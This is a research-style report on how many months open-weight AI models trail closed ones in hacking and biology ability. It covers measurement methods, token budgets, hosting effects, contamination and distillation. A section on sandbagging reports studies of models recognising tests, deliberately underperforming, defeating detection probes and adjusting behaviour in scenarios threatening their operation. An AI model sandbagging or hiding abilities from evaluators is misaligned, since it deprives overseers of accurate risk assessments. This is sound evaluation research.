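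Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach the High level without any single large jump. Open-weight models have become much more capable since then. In August 2025 the retrained gpt-oss could not solve even OpenAI's easy cyber ranges without hints. By December 2026 K3.1 Pro could sometimes take over a simulated company network with basic defences. Each developer says its release followed its own rules.

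Defenders of the rule can reply that withholding a model only slightly more capable than existing ones rarely stops other developers from releasing the next. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, attackers could still have used DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2. Withholding a model makes a real difference only when it is well ahead of other open-weight models, and in that case the company would have to withhold it under the rule.

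This is a good defence of a single release, but it doesn't defend the rule well as a policy for everyone. Each developer's model becomes part of the next developer's baseline, so companies that all follow the rule can together reach a level that none of them would have chosen. Once one open-weight model has reached a dangerous level, the rule gives no reason to withhold others that only match it.

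A fixed ceiling would correct the flaw in the rule. OpenAI in effect used one, because it checked that gpt-oss was below High as well as close to its open-weight rivals. Moonshot's stated aim has no such ceiling, so the level it allows rises whenever closed models improve. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend and set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

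A capability ceiling only works if developers agree on it before anyone crosses it. It may be too late to set the ceiling for hacking at OpenAI's High level, because GLM-5.2 has already matched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking, on AISI's short tasks. A developer that now stopped at that level would give up a competitive model while attackers kept using another developer's.

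The acceptable level of capability could arguably rise over time. Moonshot says that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, especially old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capability should spread gradually. If defences improve as fast as the models, a level that was dangerous in 2025 might be tolerable in 2027. Moonshot's 81% result doesn't show whether defences are keeping up, because it measures how well the model attacks known flaws, not how quickly people fix them.

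## How many months pass before an open-weight model matches a closed one?

In 2026, the best open-weight models matched closed models at hacking after roughly four to seven months. There is no comparable figure for hazardous biology, because the published results don't show when an open-weight model matched the closed models that first led Anthropic and OpenAI to add biology safeguards.

The capability lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well on a given test. The lag depends heavily on the choice of test. Estimates for DeepSeek V4-Pro alone range from about two months to about eight.

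### Counting back from an equal score

The simplest way to measure the lag is to test an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between their releases. AISI does this for hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched two closed models from February on short tasks, a lag of four months. On cyber ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. In July, AISI published these two results as a range of 4 to 7 months.

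The lag has to be measured from the release of the first closed model to reach the same score. CAISI found that V4-Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI had released only weeks earlier. Measuring from that release would understate the lag, because GPT-5 had reached about the same level in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 mini only made that level cheaper.

Closed models also come out at irregular intervals, so an open-weight model may not exactly match any of them. If its score falls between those of two closed models, it has caught up with the older one but not the newer one, and their release dates can be months apart.

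Tests that have become too easy make the lag look shorter than it is. V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 came out in the same month and both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, one of CAISI's high-school competition mathematics tests, so V4-Pro had no lag on that test. Epoch AI describes the same problem with early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Both models scored close to the maximum on many tests, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead at building attacks until harder tests came out.

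### Putting every model on one scale

CAISI also combines many tests into a single scale, using item response theory, the method it used to estimate V4-Pro's missing hacking results. For a model with ability θ and a task with difficulty δ,

P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For the scale that includes V4-Pro, CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 tests. Not every model has to take every test, because overlapping tasks let CAISI place all the models on the same scale.

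CAISI then converts θ into points, much like chess ratings. According to CAISI, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by 10. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4-Pro has 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4-Pro's. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 14 times out of 15, or 93% of the time. The table shows the effect of the same difference on easier and harder tasks.

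| V4-Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's expected chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The two models look almost equally good on a task that V4-Pro nearly always solves, so easy tests can hide a large difference in ability.

CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the errors are independent, the difference is 460 points plus or minus about 40, and the 93% in the table could be from 92% to 95%. The margin covers only statistical error, not the possibility that the tests were a poor choice.

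### From points to months

Converting a gap in points into a lag in months requires knowing how fast closed models improve. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. The best closed models gained roughly 460 points in that time, or a little under 60 a month.

But the gains sped up. Closed models gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had 999 points in February 2026. They gained about 260 more by the time GPT-5.5 came out in April. A 100-point gap equaled about three months at the earlier pace and less than one month at the later one.

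CAISI smooths out some of this by fitting straight trend lines to the scores of successive frontier models from the United States and China. The American line tends to be about eight months ahead, though any one Chinese release may be closer or further behind.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If open-weight models remain six months behind and closed models improve at an increasing rate, the gap in test scores widens.

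### When one score misleads

CAISI's formula assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Some tasks do this poorly, perhaps because luck plays a large part or because the grading is unreliable. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a paper on applying psychological measurement to AI, argues that test questions are not interchangeable. It describes a version of the method that gives each task a second value, its discrimination, a:

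P(success) = σ(a × (θ − δ))

When a is 1, this is CAISI's formula. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's expected success rate is 93% when a is 1 but only 69% when a is 0.3. A test made up of tasks with an a of 0.3 would make the two models look much closer than they are. CAISI chose the simpler formula because it is easier to use and predicted results well.

Either formula gives a model just one ability score, which works less well when the model's skills are uneven. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on both FrontierScience, a set of science problems, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. If one number captured a model's ability, V4-Pro should also score about the same on both tests, but it scored 74% on the science problems and 46% on the puzzles. Its 800 points are a compromise that understates its ability in science and overstates its ability at puzzles.

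The overall score also gives equal weight to five fields, only one of which is hacking, so an overall lag of eight months is a poor guide to how long dangerous abilities take to spread. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, but on CAISI's separate scale for hacking it was similar to Opus 4.6, from four months earlier.

A fitted score is also only as reliable as the results behind it. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the hacking scale using ExploitBench alone, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known browser flaws. They gave it a wider margin of error than the other models, whose scores came from more tasks and more kinds of hacking. But that margin can't show how Kimi K3 would have done at skills ExploitBench doesn't test.

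### Five estimates for DeepSeek V4-Pro

V4-Pro came out in April 2026. Testers, and DeepSeek itself, have reached very different conclusions about how far it was behind.

| Basis of the estimate | Closed model compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's nine tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
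| DeepSeek's own estimate | Leading closed models in general | 3 to 6 months |
| Tests that DeepSeek chose to report | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |

The last figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data, and it is shorter than the lag DeepSeek itself estimated. DeepSeek evidently thought its published scores did not show the full lag.

AISI's two results differ because V4-Pro was better at separate hacking tasks than at long attacks. The lag is therefore likely to be shorter for models helping with one step of an attack than for models carrying out a whole attack alone.

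The difference between CAISI's eight months and the two months suggested by DeepSeek's tests is harder to interpret. Developers tend to report tests on which their models do well, and they can do this without publishing false numbers. But two of CAISI's nine tests, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, were private, so outsiders can't inspect or repeat them. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

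V4-Pro scored 17 points below Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 and 16 points below on PortBench, the two private tests. It was ahead on four of the other seven tests, by 1 to 5 points. Based on these nine tests and CAISI's weighting, the private ones account for about 30% of the overall score, so leaving them out would probably shorten the lag.

However, V4-Pro also scored 14 points below Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose hacking puzzles are public, so the use of private tests can't explain the whole gap. Private tests are also less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

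CAISI points out that it committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it can't have picked them because V4-Pro had failed them. They could still be the wrong tests, and abstract puzzles may not deserve as much weight as all the hacking tests together. As an estimate of the gap in general ability, CAISI's eight months is more trustworthy than two months, because DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. For hacking, AISI's figures are more useful than either.

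GLM-5.2 is a similar case. Z.ai said its ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for programming and hacking, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Has the lag become shorter?

The main estimates from 2025 and 2026 cover different models and abilities, so small changes from one to the next may mean very little.

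| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
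| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacking networks | About the same as in July |

AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026. AISI did not publish the individual results from 2025, so outsiders can't check how much of the fall came from a change in the models or tests it compared.

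Epoch AI's October estimate suggests a longer lag, probably because it measures a different period. Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI's hacking scale also combines several tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on that scale, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Six to seven months is the time from those two releases to October, when Epoch AI published the estimate. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the lag was four to five months when counted from release to release, as AISI does.

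The time between releases shows how quickly open-weight developers catch up. Counting from the closed model's release to the present shows how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's best open-weight model, and that figure grows every month until a better open-weight model appears. Mantell and Stewart (2026) also warn in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

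In December, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, according to Faisal. The true lag could be longer, because an earlier closed model might have done just as well on the same ranges. Both models failed every attempt on the hardest range, which doesn't show that they are equally able, so that range adds nothing to the estimate.

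In July, AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that open-weight models have at least partly done so. The lag stayed about the same, but open-weight models became much more capable.

Open-weight developers can also catch up by training an existing model further. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, the two share a base model and every improvement came from later training. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 in a similar way, in about three months. The lag is hard to forecast because one successful round of extra training can shorten it by several months.

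Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight model would match a closed model from November 2026 between March and June 2027. This assumes that open-weight developers keep improving at a similar pace and keep publishing their weights.

### Open-weight matches for the safeguarded models

The most important comparisons are with the closed models that led developers to add safeguards or restrict access. For each, the table gives the first open-weight model to match it in a published test of the ability that caused concern. The table also includes Claude Mythos 5, a later model with safeguards.

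| Closed model | Concern | First open-weight match | Test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Biology | Not settled | None | Unknown |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biology | Not settled | None | Unknown |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Biology | Not settled | None | Unknown |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Hacking | Not settled; GLM-5.3 is close | Several | Probably 4 to 7 months |
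| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's new ranges | 4½ months |

Claude Opus 4 refused too many of SecureBio's questions for a fair comparison, and its scores on hacking tests don't show clearly how long open-weight models took to match it. CAISI's late-2025 evaluation of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking included scores for Opus 4 and several open-weight models on two such tests. On Cybench, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 49.5% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%, so an open-weight model had caught up within three months. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and the best open-weight model in the comparison scored 50.5%. Because the results differ this much between two hacking tests, neither is a good guide to how the models compare on biology.

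A retrained version of gpt-oss matched o3 on biology questions about four months after o3's release, but OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level. The published comparison did not include ChatGPT agent. V4-Pro matched GPT-5 in overall ability after about eight months, but CAISI's tests for that comparison had no separate category for hazardous biology.

The much stronger open-weight models of late 2026 probably match or beat at least one of these three models in biology. I infer this from their general progress, and no published score confirms it. A direct comparison seems most likely to appear on SecureBio's public dashboard.

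**GPT-5.3-Codex.** GLM-5.2 is the clearest match for this model, because AISI gave both the same tasks and GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty. But OpenAI's strongest reason for rating GPT-5.3-Codex High was its success on simulated networks, and GLM-5.2 did worse on AISI's simulated networks than on AISI's short tasks. Kimi K3, released in July, got slightly further than Opus 4.6 on one such network, "The Last Ones". Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex, so the lag for network attacks may have been closer to five months. Testing GPT-5.3-Codex and the open-weight models on the same network would settle this.

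In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with abilities similar to Claude Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3's skill at building complete attacks by itself. GLM-5.3 came out a little over four months after Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 may be able to do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview without doing it as well. On Epoch AI's scale, Mythos Preview scored 165 and GLM-5.3 scored 160. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of building attacks. If that held for CAISI's version of ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GLM-5.3 would score at least 43%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 41% but possibly still well below Mythos Preview's 57%.

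GLM-5.3 may not have lagged behind closed models at finding flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If Z.ai tested the public version of Fable 5, safeguards may have lowered Fable 5's score.

K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released two months after Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview at attacking networks, which seems likely, K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos Preview in this area within about six and a half months. AISI did not test K3.1 Pro's ability to build attacks on individual flaws, so the model may still trail Mythos Preview on that skill.

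### Launch dates and download dates

Developers of open-weight models sometimes offer a model through their own service before publishing its weights. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's apps and API on 23 October 2026, with the weights due by 4 November. Its lag behind Mythos 5 is about four and a half months measured to the launch, or almost five measured to the due date for the weights.

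Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its lag behind Mythos Preview is just over four months if measured to the announcement and almost five if measured to the release of the weights. Kimi K3 launched as a service 11 days before the planned release of its weights.

The launch date is better for measuring how quickly developers catch up, since the model already exists and works by then. For misuse, the date the weights are released matters more, because until then the model is effectively closed and its developer can still cancel the release.

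The starting date can be just as uncertain. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected partners. They could immediately use it to look for flaws in their own software, while a company outside the programme had to wait for a comparable model. That company had less time to prepare than the lag between the two releases.

Defenders may also not know that an open-weight model has caught up until well after its release. V4-Pro came out in April, but AISI didn't publish its comparison until July. AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came about a month after the release date for its weights, when Mythos 5 was roughly six months old.

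## Why might an outside test miss part of what a model can do?

Outside testers usually get somewhat less out of a model than a determined user could. AISI thought its July 2026 hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were probably slight underestimates. The error can be much larger when a tester stops a long task early, runs the model on a faulty host or counts refusals as failures.

Several of these problems also lower closed models' scores, so they don't necessarily distort estimates of the capability lag. But people can keep improving an open-weight model long after the test.

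### Tools and instructions

Testers often use the same software to run every model as an agent. This makes comparisons fairer, but the software may suit some models badly. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Epoch AI found that switching the software changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking.

The way a tester connects to a model can also affect its score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on one agent test differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one. The exact wording of a question seems to matter less. When Epoch AI tried different instructions and settings with gpt-oss on a science test, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and that variation could have been due to chance.

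Testers also decide whether a model may correct its mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues let six closed models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Resubmitting raised the success rate by about 9 points when the models got no feedback, and by about 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right. Someone attacking a computer often gets that feedback, because they can see whether the attack worked.

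AISI did not tune the set-up for the open-weight models it tested in July. It once gained nearly 10 percentage points from two weeks of such work on another model, which gives a rough idea of how much it may have missed.

### Small token budgets

CAISI's limits of 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-bench Verified problem and 1 million for each capture-the-flag task look tiny beside AISI's 100 million for a run through a cyber range. But CAISI heavily discounts the tokens a model reads:

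weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens, receives 400,000 new ones, and has a total input of 25 million, including everything it rereads. CAISI would count 200,000 + 92,000 + 500,000, or 792,000 weighted tokens, which is within its limit. A plain count of input and output would give 25.2 million, about ten times AISI's limit for an attempt at a short task. CAISI's budget can therefore be much larger than it looks.

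AISI and the security company Irregular measured how larger token budgets affect AI models' success at hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which would be a gain of about 5 points per doubling. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

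Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget affects them most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as t^0.7 to t^1.0, where t is the time the task takes a skilled person. If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task would need between 16 million and 40 million. This fits AISI's finding that no model completed the 20-hour attack on "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

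The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. AISI estimated that the best closed models can complete, 80% of the time, hacking tasks about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours long with 50 million.

More tokens don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues compared testers' usual token budgets with larger ones and averaged the gains across six closed models.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
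|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The typical budgets for the two programming tests were already large, which helps explain the small gains. That can't explain HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. If so, tests with small budgets probably underestimate hacking ability more than the ability to answer biology questions.

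Extra tokens also can't turn a weak model into a strong one. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance eventually levelled off, and that models trained with more computing power scored higher at any token budget.

Irregular's measure of cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, helps show which budgets are realistic for an attacker. The figure is high at very small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. An attacker who can choose among many targets has little reason to spend beyond the budget where the figure is lowest, but one who needs to break into a particular company might spend more.

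### Refusals and further training

A refused task usually counts as a failed one. If a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks but refuses a quarter of them at random, it scores 45%.

Refusals have had little effect on recent hacking results for open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's short tasks, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The effect can be much larger in biology, where the released gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's tests because of refusals alone.

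CAISI calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the tests cover only what a user can get by rewording requests.

Retraining can also make a model more capable, but testers can't easily say how much without choosing an attacker to imitate. Zhang proposes that they specify six things about the attacker in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers who use the model as released are assuming that the attacker can't or won't retrain it. That is realistic for many criminals, but not for a well-funded group with machine-learning experts.

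### Where the model runs

The same model can get different scores depending on how it is hosted. Hosts often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but rounds the weights. They also choose settings such as the maximum answer length, and a limit that is too low can cut the model off before it finishes.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers to avoid unknown changes by an outside host. It used a version with 8 bits per weight instead of 16 because Z.ai appeared to offer customers that version. Before relying on the results, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. For V4-Pro, it reproduced only DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score.

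These checks would reveal a serious fault, but probably not a small one. GLM-5.2's GPQA-Diamond score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a loss of 2 or 3 points could go unnoticed. Neither check involved a long agent task, in which a model acts hundreds of times and an occasional fault is more likely to ruin the attempt.

Artificial Analysis measured how gpt-oss-120b's scores varied between hosts soon after its release in August 2025. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, reports that the model scored 6.3 percentage points lower on GPQA-Diamond through Amazon Bedrock than through the best host. On a mathematics test, AIME 2025, it scored about 10% lower. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, notes that the mathematics results were averages of 32 runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Amazon's scores later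 improved.

A 6-point difference can be larger than the gap between two models. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by 4 points on GPQA-Diamond.

Epoch AI also ran several open-weight models through different hosts and found that every model's results varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or incomplete answers, and others set a lower length limit than they advertised. For gpt-oss, one host didn't receive the setting that controls how much the model reasons, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after several tries as wrong answers, so its results exaggerate the differences a careful tester would see.

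The hosts had the most trouble with new models, running the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Testers want to assess a model soon after release, when hosting faults are most likely.

How a model is hosted can also limit which tests are possible. For this reason, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 before its weights were public. They don't give details about the hosting, but Epoch AI notes that testers may avoid sending private tests to a developer's own service for data-security reasons. AISI planned to give Kimi K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro once it could download the weights.

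### Could a model fail on purpose?

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains how this could hide a dangerous ability, since a model that looks harmless in testing may face fewer restrictions. There is good evidence that open-weight models can tell some tests from ordinary use, but little evidence that they deliberately fail tests of dangerous capabilities.

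Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They recorded how each model's internal activity differed between prompts mentioning a real user and prompts mentioning an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the same difference separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test.

In all six models, the best internal measure distinguished test questions from real conversations moderately well. Given one of each, it would pick out the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at least 93.9% of each model's written responses gave no sign that the model knew about the test. Reading what a model writes is therefore a poor way to check whether it has recognised a test.

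The measure may have partly picked up differences in style, because questions from an honesty test don't look much like ordinary conversations. Heidari and colleagues also didn't measure whether recognising a test made the models perform worse.

Larger models may be better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability rose with size in several model families, including Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are far larger, and it is uncertain whether the pattern continues at that size.

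The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports higher rates of test detection in newer models. Neo Research put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and found that Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, GLM 5.1 in 39% and V4-Pro in 17%. These scenarios test a model's behaviour rather than its abilities, so the results provide little evidence about whether it would hide a skill at hacking or biology.

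AISI searched transcripts of its past tests for models reasoning about underperforming on purpose (sandbagging) and found none. It thought undetected sandbagging was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

A transcript search could miss a model that hides its intentions well, as a later AISI experiment showed. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team trained some models to do badly on certain tests, and another tried to identify those models using ten methods. Reading the models' answers and asking them to admit doing badly on purpose both failed. Measures of internal activity worked better, but the first team learned to make those measures unreliable.

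Retraining was the most effective way to recover hidden ability. Training a model on one correct solution from the same test restored its full performance every time. The method was less useful for detecting sandbagging because it also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. It also requires a correct solution, which is hard to provide for open-ended work. Anyone can try retraining an open-weight model, but an outside tester needs the developer's help to retrain a closed one.

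### Filters off, refusals on

In its capability tests, CAISI ran Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off, but every model, including GLM-5.2, kept its refusal training.

Testing the closed models without filters is a reasonable way to compare the models' skills, because filters would make the closed models look weaker. It's less suitable for comparing what attackers can get from the models, because most attackers wouldn't have unfiltered access to the closed models but could remove the restriction that the test leaves on GLM-5.2.

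The remaining restriction probably barely affected GLM-5.2's hacking scores, since the model refused so few technical tasks. A biology comparison under the same rules could understate an open-weight model's abilities much more.

### Would better testing change the lag?

Better tools and larger budgets would raise closed models' scores too. If both kinds of model gained equally, open-weight models would be more dangerous than their scores suggest but no closer to the frontier.

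The best direct evidence on token budgets is that raising AISI's limit to 50 million tokens per short task didn't change which closed models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched. Barry also found a lag of several months behind closed models using a different combination of hacking tests, so the general size of the lag doesn't seem to depend on AISI's method.

Larger budgets might even help the best closed models more. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. On "The Last Ones", it saw Mythos Preview still improving at 100 million tokens, while GLM-5.2 had levelled off. AISI also reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest of its short tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks can hardly show such a gain.

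Other causes affect open-weight models more. Closed models usually run on servers their developers have chosen and checked, so faulty hosting is less likely to affect them. Epoch AI found that the choice of agent software mattered more for weaker models. And most attackers can retrain only the models they can download.

Price also matters, because AISI gives each model the same number of tokens, while an attacker has a fixed amount of money. At the prices AISI used, the cost of one full range run with Opus 4.6 would buy almost twice as many tokens from GLM-5.2. If each doubling of tokens added about 5 percentage points, GLM-5.2 would gain a little less than 5. The same money would pay for about six doublings with V4-Pro, although the model would probably stop improving well before then.

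The published lag is therefore a fairly good estimate of how far apart the models are under equal conditions. For an attacker who can retrain a model and wants the most from a limited budget, the lag is probably shorter, but no published test has measured how much shorter.

### Results at release are a lower bound

Unless a score is inflated, it shows the least a model can do. Later users may get more out of the model with better tools, larger budgets or further training, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. AISI expects that as tokens get cheaper, more people may be able to afford to use abilities that once cost too much.

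Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 show how much a model can improve after its first test. Moonshot and Z.ai made them by training earlier models further, within two or three months of releasing those models. A test of Kimi K3 in July could not have measured what further training would enable it to do by October. Outsiders would probably improve a model less, because few attackers have the companies' expertise and computing power.

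Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A low score is still useful if the tester made a serious effort, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss. But it can't rule out that someone might achieve more with methods that don't exist yet.

Attackers may have little reason to spend years improving an old model. Anyone who wants a capable open-weight model in 2028 will probably download a newer one, as long as developers keep publishing them. If developers stop, the models already public will be the best ones available without restrictions, and people will have much more reason to improve them.

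## Why might an outside test overstate the danger?

A model can score high without having the skill that testers wanted to measure. In a study of six models on 240 hacking challenges, only 73% of the correct answers came from an attack that the model had visibly carried out. The gap between open-weight and closed models has also been smaller on public tests than on private tests, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

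### Familiar questions

Contamination lets a model remember an answer instead of working it out. It can happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of web text and people post solutions to public tests online. A developer can also tune a model to a public test without using its questions, for example by training it on very similar tasks.

Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), which tested Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, notes that these models' training cutoff dates aren't public, so the data may have included some of the test. Testers therefore check whether scores drop on new questions. In *CTFusion* (2026), AI agents scored 6.3% on unpublished challenges in live hacking competitions, compared with 14.4% on an older public set. Contamination may explain only part of the difference, since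 the live challenges could have been harder.

The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* looked for the same effect in the capability lag. For each of 17 tests, it set a series of score levels and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each level. The recent lag was about 4 to 6 months on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. But the public and private tests measure different skills, and none of the 17 is a dedicated test of hacking or hazardous biology. Faulty outside hosts may also have lowered open-weight models' scores on some private tests.

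CAISI's two programming tests allow a closer comparison. SWE-bench Verified is public, while CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private.

| Model | Access | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed, small | 73% | 41% |

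GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. The wider gap could be a sign of contamination or tuning to the public test, or PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, shows the same pattern. A drop on a private test is a reason to distrust a public score, but it doesn't prove that the developer trained on the answers.

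### Learning from closed models' answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers in February 2026 of distilling their models. A model trained this way might copy the original model's answers to common kinds of question without acquiring the ability behind them. If so, it would do well on familiar tests and worse on new tasks.

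In an April memo quoted by Defense One (2026), the White House said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested the claim on ten hacking scenarios. His team had found the flaws and not made them public, so a model could not have memorised them. Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with good public scores, did badly, as the White House would expect. But GLM 5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, which Z.ai had allegedly distilled to make GLM 5.1. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat it.

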